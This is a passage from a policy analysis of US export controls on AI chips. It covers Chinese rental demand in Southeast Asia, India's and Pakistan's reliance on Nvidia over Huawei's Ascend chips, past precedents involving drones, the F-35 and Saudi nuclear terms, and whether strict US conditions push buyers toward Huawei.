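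Much of Singapore's importance comes from the deals its companies arrange rather than the data centers it hosts. Nvidia billed customers there for 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 but sent less than 2 percent of its shipments to the country. A control based on where chips are shipped would therefore miss many of these deals. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, have also trained models on chips leased from operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware.

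Indonesia has fewer AI data centres, but its operators also serve Chinese customers. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai company. Based on the B200's figures, that is about seven times the November rule's threshold. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, about 21 times the threshold. Indonesia's "free and active" foreign policy doesn't help Indosat if the company needs an American licence to keep a Chinese customer.

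Thailand probably has the most to lose after Malaysia, given its high share of Chinese demand. In early 2025 it approved a TikTok data-hosting investment worth about $3.8 billion. At least one of the companies that the United States blacklisted with Megaspeed is in Thailand. Huawei has run cloud data centres there for years, so a Thai ministry that wanted to try Ascend chips would have an experienced local supplier. That might help with a government chatbot, but it would do little for a Thai operator whose Chinese tenants want Nvidia chips.

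Vietnam is the most useful comparison, because it had been under a licence requirement for three years by the time its neighbours got one. In April 2024, six months after the requirement was announced, Vietnam's largest technology company, FPT, presented plans for a $200 million AI centre using Nvidia chips rather than turning to Huawei. The Vietnamese government has repeatedly asked Washington to move it to a less restrictive country group. Vietnam has reasons to distrust Chinese technology, including a dispute over the South China Sea, so Malaysia or Thailand might react differently. But Vietnam's experience is decent evidence that a licence requirement alone does not push a country to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, at least when Washington grants the licences.

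### What could change in early 2027?

Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence for large Chinese customers. If BIS approves most applications, the halt in shipments may be a costly delay. If it refuses them, operators will have to find new tenants, and American cloud companies are the obvious candidates because they can still import chips without individual licences. Malaysian companies would then keep some of the rent but lose much of the cloud business.

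China could also try to bargain on its companies' behalf. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026, with two-thirds of the rented part in Southeast Asia:

0.23 × ⅔ ≈ 15 percent

China therefore has a strong interest in the rule, and its trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January. China can threaten to restrict rare earth exports, which gives it much more bargaining power than Malaysia has. If Malaysian operators get any relief in January, it might be more because of that threat than because of the prospect of Ascend chips in Kuala Lumpur.

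The sovereign cloud would be a clearer test of Malaysia's own leverage. If Telekom Malaysia chose Huawei, Washington would have to decide whether to punish a friendly government for using the 910C. If Malaysia chose American chips, the terms of the deal would matter more than the choice of supplier. A US promise of faster licences for Malaysian-owned operators, made while Malaysia was still considering Huawei, would be the best evidence so far that a Southeast Asian government had used the Chinese alternative to win a concession from the United States.

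## What leverage do India and its neighbours have?

India is very unlikely to buy accelerators from Huawei, but it can import Nvidia's best chips without an American licence. Pakistan has much closer ties to China and needs a licence for those chips, but the accelerators it is known to have are also Nvidia's. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka are not publicly known to have bought Huawei's Ascend chips.

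### Does Indian law rule out Huawei?

In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indians died. The next month, India's finance ministry tightened its rules for government purchases. Under Rule 144(xi) of the General Financial Rules, bidders from countries that share a land border with India must register with a government committee and get clearance from the home and foreign ministries. China was plainly the target, although the rule doesn't name it.

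A second rule, in force since June 2021, allows telecom operators to connect new equipment only if India's National Cyber Security Coordinator has approved it as coming from a trusted source. Huawei does not appear to have won approval, and India also left it out of the country's 5G trials.

Neither rule bans Ascend chips outright. The telecoms directive covers network equipment and the purchasing rule covers public contracts, so a private Indian company could probably install Ascend chips in its own data centre without breaking either. It would risk losing government customers and still face the American legal warning about Ascend.

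India could also relax its policy. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the finance ministry planned to drop the registration rule as relations with China improved. Officials could still reject Huawei on security grounds. They have been more open to Chinese software. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

### What does India buy instead?

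Private cloud companies own most of the chips offered by the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The Mission signs these companies up through tenders and subsidises the price that Indian researchers and start-ups pay them. The first round, in January 2025, offered 18,693 accelerators, of which about 77 percent were Nvidia's two best chips of the time (12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s). Most of the rest also came from American designers, such as AMD and Intel. The total had passed 38,000 by late 2025, and in February 2026 Vaishnaw announced another 20,000.

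Private orders are now much larger. Yotta, an Indian data centre company, plans to order 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Nvidia says Yotta's Shakti Cloud already has over 16,000 H100s. The conglomerates Reliance and Larsen & Toubro and the model developer Sarvam also rely on Nvidia chips for AI projects, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026).

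Excluding Huawei probably reduces India's bargaining power only slightly on orders as large as Yotta's. Matching the arithmetic throughput of Yotta's GB300s alone would take about 200,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, or 13 percent of all the AI chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Huawei could be a real alternative for a small government chatbot, though, and India has mostly given up that option.

### India's objections to the AI Diffusion Rule

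Yotta's planned GB300s alone would have exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year cap of about 790 million TPP for India:

45,000 × 36,000 = 1.62 billion TPP

Yotta could have applied for validated status to avoid the cap, but it would then have depended on a decision in Washington. In January 2025 the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry group, said the rule would do little harm at first but could delay or shrink data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips.

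The Indian government mostly negotiated on the matter. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Washington in February 2025, he and President Trump promised a joint roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India, including ways to remove obstacles. That May, Reuters reported that India had asked for the same treatment as Britain, Australia and Japan on exports of AI technology and semiconductors. Days later, the Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

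The cap on India ended, but so did the caps on every other middle-tier country, including some with far less influence, so the timing is poor evidence that Indian pressure worked. The United States also does not appear to have given India the formal equality it requested.

Chips came up again in February 2026, when India and the United States published a framework for an interim trade agreement. They said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs, and cooperate on export controls. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years. The framework set no chip quota or safeguard conditions, and it did not guarantee that India would stay free of licensing. India already wanted GPUs, so it gave up little by agreeing to the GPU clause.

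### Which of India's other strengths have worked?

A buyer without a good outside option can still have bargaining power if the seller gains a lot from the deal. If neither side gets anything without an agreement, the Nash solution splits the surplus equally, so a rise in the surplus from 70 to 100 increases the buyer's payoff from 35 to 50. India's large market might help it this way, although the effect is smaller while Nvidia can sell the same chips to other buyers.

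The record so far suggests that India's market size gives it little leverage over the United States. India's large market did not get it into the top tier of US chip export rules in January 2025, and in August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. The February 2026 framework cut the rate to 18 percent, but only after India made concessions. Two weeks later the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, so India would soon have received part of that relief anyway.

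American cloud companies have a large stake in India. In late 2025 Google pledged $15 billion, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, though Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses. These companies have good reason to lobby against a chip cap that would leave their data centres empty. But Washington can satisfy them by exempting American companies, as it did in Southeast Asia, while still requiring a licence for the Indian company Yotta.

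India's engineers are valuable too. The Indian government often says that the country has a fifth of the world's chip designers, and many of them work for American companies. Trump still imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas in September 2025, although Indians receive about 70 percent of H-1B visas. India would also struggle to use its engineers as a threat, because driving away their employers would hurt its own workers.

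Domestic chips are further off. Tata Electronics is building a factory in Gujarat with the Taiwanese company PSMC, but the factory's most advanced process will be 28-nanometre, a technology from around 2011. TSMC makes the H100 on a process several generations newer. The government wants an Indian-designed GPU by about 2030, but it would probably have to be made in a foreign factory, so it could still fall under US rules. These projects do not appear to have led to any American concession on chips.

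Diplomatic weight has the best record as a source of leverage. In 2018 the United States moved India to Country Group A:5, the group of close partners that the UAE joined in 2026. India gained this status through years of defence cooperation, with no Chinese alternative involved, but it did not get India into the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November 2026 rule is harder to interpret. BIS left India off its new list of countries with a diversion risk, but that may be because India posed less of a problem. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, said the four Southeast Asian countries on the list had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026).

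But in October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai drug company had shipped about $300 million of advanced Dell AI servers to Russia. BIS could have cited this as a reason to add India to the list, so diplomatic considerations may have helped India. They did not help Singapore, which had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, two months before India did. The low risk of chips reaching China through India seems to explain India's treatment better than its bargaining skill does.

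### Would India accept location checks?

The Indian government does not appear to have taken a public position on location verification or other chip-level safeguards. It may soon need one, because Yotta rents out accelerators and so probably falls under the new Nvidia requirement described in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

India's treatment of other hardware suggests it would want to inspect such a tool. Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected security cameras have had to submit their hardware, software and source code to Indian laboratories before selling new models. The rule was mainly a response to fears of Chinese spying, but it applies to manufacturers from every country.

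India also has reason to worry about being cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A remote off-switch on Yotta's chips would expose far more Indian users to the same risk, so India would find a location check easier to accept, particularly if it could examine the code.

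### Has Pakistan used its Chinese option?

China supplied about 80 percent of Pakistan's imported weapons in the early 2020s, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China has also financed many of the country's roads and power stations. If political ties were enough to make a country choose Ascend chips, Pakistan should be among the first buyers.

Pakistan's known AI clusters use Nvidia chips rather than Chinese ones. In November 2025 the mobile operator Telenor Pakistan and the data centre company Data Vault launched an AI cloud in Karachi. Arab News' *Pakistan launches first locally hosted AI cloud* (2025) describes it as a way to keep sensitive national data inside the country, and Dawn's *Pakistan’s AI potential being unlocked with local data centre* (2025) confirms that the cloud offers Nvidia GPUs.

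The fullest account of Pakistan's access to Nvidia chips comes from The Lahore Times, a small outlet. Imran and Siddiqui (2026), in *Jensen Huang Spy Scandal Puts Pakistan's Nvidia Chip Pipeline Under Scrutiny*, report that Data Vault says it obtained more than 3,000 Nvidia GPUs after passing technical, compliance and financing checks under US export rules. In July 2026 the state-owned National Telecommunication Corporation signed a three-year contract with Data Vault for government AI services on A100, H200 and B200 chips. Indus Cloud, another Pakistani company, launched an H200 cluster in August. Supermicro has studied whether to install larger Blackwell systems in Karachi, which would need separate US approval.

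Huawei could have supplied an order of this size. If all 3,000 of Data Vault's GPUs were H100s, matching their 8-bit arithmetic would take

3,000 × 1,979 ÷ 1,030 ≈ 5,800 of Huawei's 950DTs

That is about 0.4 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Data Vault went through American licensing anyway. It opened its data centre in 2025, before the 950DT was on sale, so it had to choose between Nvidia and older Ascend chips.

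Chinese companies are more prominent in data centres and cloud services than in the chips themselves. In July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif opened Karakoram-01, an 8.5-megawatt data centre near Islamabad (Pakistan Today, *PM inaugurates Sky47 data centre in Islamabad*, 2026). China's ZTE launched it with Sky47, the Pakistani operator (Telecompaper, *ZTE, SKY47 launch Karakoram-01 AI-ready data centre campus in Pakistan*). The site will offer AI computing to ministries, banks and hospitals (Bilal, *PM Shehbaz Launches Pakistan's First AI-Ready Data Center Campus*, 2026). Nobody has publicly said which accelerators it uses.

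Startup.pk's *What Is Sky47* describes two more projects with Huawei. One is a data centre that uses Huawei hardware at technology parks run by the air force. The other is a $230 million data centre that the Gul Ahmed Energy Group plans to open in 2027. Sky47 also has military links, since a foundation run by the armed forces owns about 40 percent of its parent company, Mari Energies.

Military-linked buyers may have more reason to choose Chinese partners. BIS has put many Pakistani companies on the Entity List over the country's nuclear and missile programmes, and a licence for a data centre with military ties could be hard to get. Karakoram-01 could hold about 5,300 of Huawei's 950DTs, ignoring cooling and ordinary servers. If it runs on Ascend chips, Pakistan would be the clearest example of a buyer using the Chinese alternative.

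Two Pakistani provincial governments are also talking to Huawei. Sindh signed a memorandum on government cloud services in October 2026, and its proposed cloud would include AI computing infrastructure (The Express Tribune, *Sindh taps Huawei to build an AI-powered future*, 2026). Punjab discussed seven data centres with Huawei and agreed that the company would train 1,000 young people (The Express Tribune, *Punjab, Huawei to expand AI cooperation*, 2026). Neither announcement mentions a purchase of Ascend chips. The training may matter more in the long run, because few engineers outside China know Huawei's software.

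### Bangladesh and Sri Lanka

There is less evidence about Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. Neither appears to have announced a large purchase of US or Chinese accelerators, or a specific offer of Ascend chips from Huawei. ZTE built Bangladesh's national data centre with a Chinese loan, and Huawei supplies telecoms equipment in both countries, so Chinese companies would have local contacts if they wanted to sell accelerators there.

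| Country | US licence needed by destination? | Known accelerators | Chinese involvement in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Over 38,000 in the IndiaAI Mission, mostly Nvidia; Yotta plans to order 95,000 more | Largely excluded from telecoms and public contracts |
| Pakistan | Yes, since 2023 | More than 3,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Data Vault; an H200 cluster at Indus Cloud | ZTE and Huawei data centre projects; Huawei talks with two provinces |
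| Bangladesh | No | No large purchase documented | ZTE-built national data centre |
| Sri Lanka | No | No large purchase documented | Huawei telecoms equipment |

The November 2026 control on renting computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies applies in all four countries.

### India and Pakistan compared

India and Pakistan have opposite relationships with China but have bought the same brand of chip. This suggests that product quality, including software and availability, has mattered more than political alignment in their choice of accelerators. Pakistan's use of Chinese companies for data centres and cloud services supports this, because ZTE and Huawei are much more competitive in those services than in accelerators.

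Pakistan's relations with Washington were also improving when it bought its chips. Trump hosted the army chief, Asim Munir, at the White House in June 2025. Pakistan depends on an IMF loan programme and its banks need access to dollars, so the American warning about Ascend may have deterred it more than it would have deterred a richer country. Either factor could have favoured Nvidia even if the Chinese chips had been better.

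Political alignment seems to have affected the terms more than access to Chinese chips has. Pakistan has a more usable Chinese alternative than India but faces stricter American rules, the reverse of what a simple bargaining model predicts. American officials worry about Pakistan's missile programme and about technology reaching China. Pakistan's ties to Beijing make a threat to buy from Huawei credible, but they also add to the second worry and so give officials a reason to keep the licence requirement.

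## What happened when conditions were attached to other technologies?

Gulf buyers had to choose between accepting American conditions and buying elsewhere long before AI chips mattered. The United States refused to sell armed drones to most countries, then loosened its rules after China sold them instead. When American officials made the sale of F-35 fighter jets conditional on limits on Huawei, the UAE kept Huawei and went without the jets. Saudi Arabia rejected American terms for nuclear cooperation for more than a decade and got softer ones in 2026, although no rival supplier is known to have offered it the technology that the United States wanted it to give up.

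These three cases cannot show how often conditions fail. They are well known because the two sides quarrelled, whereas Gulf states have accepted resale limits and inspections on ordinary American weapons for decades with little publicity. All three also involve the UAE. The cases are more useful for working out what a buyer needs to resist conditions.

### Armed drones

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which members should normally refuse to export. The Reaper, the main American armed drone, exceeds both thresholds. US policy also kept weapons off some smaller aircraft, such as the Predator XP, an unarmed export model that the UAE ordered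 in 2013.

China is not a member of the regime. It applied to join in 2004, but the members turned it down, partly because of its past violations, according to the Lowy Institute. China has promised to follow the rules anyway, but nobody can easily check whether it does.

China exported 181 drones to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, and 163 of them could carry out strikes, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which uses figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The shares it gives for the largest buyers work out as follows:

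| Buyer | Share of Chinese drone exports | Number of drones |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22.1% | 40 |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.3% | 35 |
| Egypt | 15.5% | 28 |
| Pakistan | 13.8% | 25 |

Janes (2020) also lists Indonesia among the countries flying Chinese armed drones. By 2025 China was exporting combat drones to 18 countries, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025).

The UAE and Iraq both turned to China after failing to buy the American Predator drone (South China Morning Post, *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*). The Chinese drones were adequate substitutes. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, rates the CH-4 and Wing Loong I as roughly similar to the Predator, by then retired from the US Air Force, and the later Wing Loong II as more advanced. Iraq's air force said its CH-4s had carried out more than 260 strikes against Islamic State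 by 2018.

Keeping the aircraft flying was harder. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one fully mission-ready CH-4 out of more than ten. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year.

Price may explain some of these purchases better than American policy does. Herlevi (2023) told a US congressional commission that affordability is the most important reason countries buy Chinese arms. That is plausible for Iraq but less so for the UAE, which was evidently willing to pay a great deal for American drones. When Washington finally agreed to sell it armed drones, the UAE ordered 18 MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, for $2.97 billion, or about $165 million each with equipment and support.

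The United States loosened its policy in July 2020, when it began treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category, and again in 2025. By then buyers had other suppliers. Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense* attributes China's success to low prices, fast delivery and few political conditions. Turkey had also become a major exporter, and Saudi Arabia ordered Turkey's Akinci drone in 2023.

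The drone case is strong evidence about what happens when the United States refuses to sell, but much weaker evidence about what happens when it attaches conditions to a sale. The UAE was choosing between a Chinese armed drone and none, whereas a Malaysian company that has to install location software can still buy Nvidia's chips.

### The F-35 and Huawei's 5G network

In January 2021, in the last days of President Trump's first term, the UAE signed letters of agreement worth about $23 billion. The letters covered up to 50 F-35s for $10.4 billion, MQ-9B drones and $10 billion of munitions, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington's *Statement on Letters of Agreement for UAE Defense Package* (2021). No Arab country had the F-35, a stealth fighter. The Biden administration reviewed the package and said in April that the sale would go ahead.

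American officials wanted limits on how and where the UAE could use the F-35s. TRT World (2021) reported that Emirati officials called these limits a violation of their country's sovereignty. Washington also wanted the UAE to restrict its relations with China. Defense Mirror's *US ‘Taken Aback’ by UAE’s Decision to Suspend F-35 Sale Talks* (2021) describes a demand to remove Huawei's 5G equipment within four years. That article relays Chinese media and would be weak evidence alone, but Bloomberg had reported the same deadline in June 2021, along with the Emiratis' wish for more time and an affordable replacement.

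On 14 December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks. An Emirati official blamed technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of costs and benefits, according to The War Zone's *UAE F-35 Stealth Fighter Deal Hangs by a Thread*. The same official still called the United States the country's preferred supplier of advanced weapons.

Earlier that month the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interprets the order as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions. If so, the attempt failed. The Rafale is a capable aircraft but not a stealth fighter, and the Emirati air force said the Rafale would complement the F-35 rather than replace it.

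C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance* reported soon afterwards that the UAE continued to work with Huawei. The UAE is not publicly known to have received any F-35s since. The United States lost a large sale and did not get Huawei out of the network. It did get the UAE to stop construction at a port near Abu Dhabi where American intelligence suspected that China was building a military facility.

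Two years later G42 agreed to remove its Chinese equipment, so the UAE does not refuse every demand of this kind. But Huawei's 5G equipment was already installed across the country, and no American company sold a full replacement. The UAE could also defend itself reasonably well without the F-35.

Washington also toughened its terms after the UAE had signed, and chip buyers face the same risk. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that inconsistent American policies on chips leave partners unsure how to plan.

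### Nuclear power

American companies can export reactors only to countries that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the US, known as a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The hardest disputes over these agreements concern enrichment, which raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country can use either to make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

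In 2009 the UAE promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and American officials came to call this the "gold standard". Of the 26 US nuclear cooperation agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet it, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). The UAE gave up little, because most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. The UAE also secured a clause that lets it seek revised terms if the United States gives a neighbour a more generous deal.

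The UAE then bought its four reactors from South Korea. The Korean design included American technology, so the sale also needed US approval. A sale of Korean accelerators might need it for the same reason.

Saudi Arabia refused to renounce uranium enrichment, and the talks continued for more than a decade. It also refused the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for undeclared nuclear activity. Meanwhile, it sought bids from companies in Russia, China, France and South Korea to build two large reactors, and explored for uranium with the Chinese bidder.

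These companies could probably have supplied reactors, but it is doubtful that any would have supplied enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the Saudi deal, points out that neither Russia nor China has given the kingdom this technology, despite working with it on nuclear projects. Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so it would lose money if a customer made its own. Menton agrees that neither country has shown much interest in exporting enrichment.

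The United States gave way anyway, and the agreement it signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 does not require the Additional Protocol. Instead, the IAEA would apply extra safeguards only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States, with 24 hours' notice of an inspection, or two hours if inspectors are already there. The agreement also allows enrichment in Saudi Arabia, only if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no reason to start soon because the Saudis "don't even have a nuclear reactor yet."

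In return, Saudi Arabia in November 2025 accepted American companies as its "partners of choice", a phrase the Congressional Research Service (2026) takes from a White House announcement. Confidential letters reportedly commit it to some period of exclusivity with American suppliers. If so, Saudi Arabia, like G42, has given up part of its alternative to those suppliers to get a deal.

The Trump administration sent its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress on 24 August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that it will come into force later in December, although the new Congress could obstruct it. Trump has said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would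 wait for him to back down.

Rival reactor makers probably helped Saudi Arabia, because the administration wanted the contracts for American companies. But the kingdom had other leverage. It had made nuclear cooperation a condition for recognising Israel, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, and the Biden administration badly wanted that recognition. It could also generate electricity from its own oil and gas for as long as the talks lasted.

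### What did the buyers who held out have in common?

| Case | How good was the substitute? | Could the rival deliver? | How intrusive were the US terms? | Did Washington have other leverage? | Who moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | Close to an older American model | Yes, by the dozen | Mostly a refusal to sell | Yes, but it did not stop the purchases | The United States, years later |
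| F-35 and 5G | Rafale lacked stealth; Huawei's 5G was competitive | Yes | Very: limits on using the jets and replacing network equipment | Yes, the UAE relied on American defence | Neither on the jets or Huawei; the UAE on the port |
| UAE nuclear deal, 2009 | Good for reactors | Yes, with US approval | Very, but cheap to accept | Yes, the same | The UAE |
| Saudi nuclear deal, 2026 | Good for reactors; no known offer of enrichment | Reactors probably, enrichment doubtful | Very | Yes, but the Saudis had leverage too | Mainly the United States |

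The quality of the substitute does not explain these results by itself. Saudi Arabia did best in the case where rival suppliers were least likely to provide what Washington was withholding. Ranking the conditions by how intrusive they were does not help much either. The UAE permanently gave up enrichment, a large concession of sovereignty on paper, but would not replace a working phone network.

The buyers who held out against American conditions could all manage without the American product for years. The UAE had Chinese drones and French jets, and Saudi Arabia had oil. Defence ties gave Washington leverage in every case but did not guarantee that buyers would accept its conditions.

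### How far do these cases apply to AI chips?

The most direct comparison comes from *H200*, by the technology policy researcher James Lewis. He notes that the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, which then built its own, and argues that American refusals created strong competitors in Turkey, Israel and China. He expected similar results from the AI Diffusion Rule. He adds that foreign satellite makers won customers by advertising products that had no American parts and so were not subject to American export rules.

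Lewis is right that a refusal can create a rival, but drones were much easier to copy than advanced chips. Turkey's best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, used an Austrian engine and a Canadian camera, and when Canada stopped supplying the camera in 2020, a Turkish company made one instead. Huawei cannot replace scarce high-bandwidth memory so easily. Lewis describes military jet engines as a partial success for export controls because it is hard to learn how to build them. In this respect, advanced chips are more like jet engines than drones.

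He also includes American limits on encryption, which largely ended around 2000. *Sovereign by necessity?* makes the same comparison, but for published AI models, which, unlike accelerators, people can download and copy at almost no cost.

Drones and AI chips are also bought in very different quantities. China had supplied the UAE with about 40 drones by 2018, and a single drone is useful on its own. G42's first approval alone was for up to 35,000 Nvidia chips. The drone case is therefore a better guide to a ministry that wants a few hundred Ascend chips than to a Gulf data centre.

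Software also makes switching harder for chip buyers than for buyers of drones or 5G equipment. A drone comes with its own control station, and 5G equipment follows international standards, so a customer's phone works whether the antenna is from Huawei or Ericsson. A company that has written its programs for Nvidia's CUDA has no such standard to rely on. The F-35 is a closer comparison because its owners depend on American software updates and spare parts for decades. Iraq's grounded CH-4 drones show the risk for buyers of Ascend chips, who would also rely on their supplier's engineers.

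AI chip buyers would find it hard to wait as long as Saudi Arabia did. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips more than doubled in the three years between the H100 and the B300, so a cloud company that negotiated for ten years would lose its customers long before it won better terms. Delay after an order is especially expensive. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) warns that slow approvals can seriously reduce the return on an investment, because chips are at their best only briefly before the next generation appears.

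Because chips age quickly, the two sides also cannot fix their terms for long. A reactor can run for 60 years, and the Saudi agreement is meant to last 30, but a data centre operator has to buy new chips every few years to stay competitive. Each time, Washington can ask for stricter terms and the buyer can reconsider Huawei's chips.

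## Do strict US terms push buyers toward Chinese suppliers?

No foreign buyer is publicly known to have chosen Huawei's Ascend chips because American safeguards were too strict. Huawei has offered the chips in several countries since 2025. Its most detailed known offer, to Egypt in August 2026, led the State Department to start organising an American counter-offer. But Huawei has approached countries with loose US terms as well as countries with strict ones, and by early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a completed export.

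The claim that strict terms help China is still worth taking seriously. It is most convincing when Washington refuses to sell or takes a long time to decide, and much less so when Washington sells promptly and asks for reports or a location check.

### How a few lost sales could help Huawei

The argument depends on a sequence of events that could take several years:

1. A licence requirement, a cap or a monitoring duty makes American chips more expensive or less certain.
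2. A few buyers choose Huawei instead.
3. Their orders bring Huawei revenue, practice in serving foreign customers, and engineers who know how to program its chips.
4. Huawei and outside developers use this experience to improve the chips and the software.
5. The next buyer finds a better product and more people who can run it, so it may refuse a condition that it would once have accepted.

Strict terms could therefore weaken the American bargaining position later even if they cost few sales now.

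American companies made this case against the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, warned that country caps would push the world toward other technologies. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent and hand it to China. His figure is hard to defend, because the rule did not restrict sales inside the United States and exempted 18 allies and partners.

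Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued more cautiously in February 2025 that middle-tier countries would turn to other suppliers if they could not count on American chips, and that China could then spread its AI technology as it had spread its 5G equipment. He objected mainly to the limits on the number of chips and was willing to keep security standards for data centres. In May he told a Senate hearing that whichever country's technology spread first would be hard to displace. The Australian university UTS (2025) treats that hearing, the American warning about Ascend and the Gulf chip deals as signs that the AI race was becoming a contest between blocs.

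David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, called for fewer chip restrictions while in Saudi Arabia that month, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*.

These advocates had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft and Oracle were building data centres in countries whose chip imports the rule would have capped. Sacks, a venture capitalist, kept some technology investments under ethics waivers. Some supporters of the rule had commercial interests too. Anthropic publicly supported it, as Just Security notes, while its rival OpenAI was a partner in G42's campus in Abu Dhabi.

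Some people with no obvious stake in American chip sales make the same argument. In Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*, Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, says that US restrictions could lead developing countries to buy whatever non-American systems they can get, even slower ones.

### Can Huawei export enough chips to matter?

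Critics of the argument usually point first to China's limited supply of AI chips. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, argued in 2025 that China could hardly export many when it did not have enough for itself. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations that December, estimated that Huawei would make about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI later produced a similar estimate.

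This reply is strong for Gulf-sized projects, but a small government cluster would take only a tiny part of Huawei's output. Just Security agrees that China cannot match the American offers to the Gulf. But it suggests that Beijing may hope to lock in users by getting them to run Chinese models on Huawei chips, even in small clusters.

A small sale could also reassure other buyers. A completed order would show that foreigners want the chips and that Huawei can deliver them, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026). A ministry in a second country would probably rather copy a working project than go first.

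### Would Huawei improve anyway?

Beijing had decided to support its chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the October 2022 controls. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, has argued on similar grounds that export controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency.

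Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that US export controls had energized Chinese companies and increased their government support. He is probably right about demand inside China, since companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have more reason to make Huawei's chips work. But he was talking about restrictions on China, which differ from conditions on sales to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

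Huawei can already sell every Ascend chip it makes, so a foreign order would currently add very little to its revenue or its manufacturing experience. At the price Reuters reported for China, the 2,008 chips offered to Egypt would bring in about $75 million, compared with Huawei's yearly revenue of over $100 billion.

Foreign developers are harder for Beijing to provide. Huawei counts only about 3,200 monthly active developers outside the company. If a foreign project taught 300 engineers to program Ascend chips, and they kept using them, the count would grow by more than 9 percent. Those engineers would also learn to solve problems for customers who do not work in Chinese. As long as Huawei's chips are scarce, the argument therefore depends much more on software and reputation than on money.

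### Does a lost customer matter while Nvidia's chips are scarce?

While its chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace most buyers that refuse American terms, so the United States loses little revenue. But Huawei still gains a customer, which is the main worry. Scarcity may even make this worse in countries that suppliers serve last. Sherif Shaltout works for Cassava Technologies, an African data centre group that uses Nvidia's chips. In EnterpriseAM's *Pan-African tech group Cassava plans to enter Egypt’s data center market* (2026), he says that export controls and access to GPUs can slow projects, "with Africa often not prioritized". A buyer facing a long wait might turn to Huawei even if the American terms were generous.

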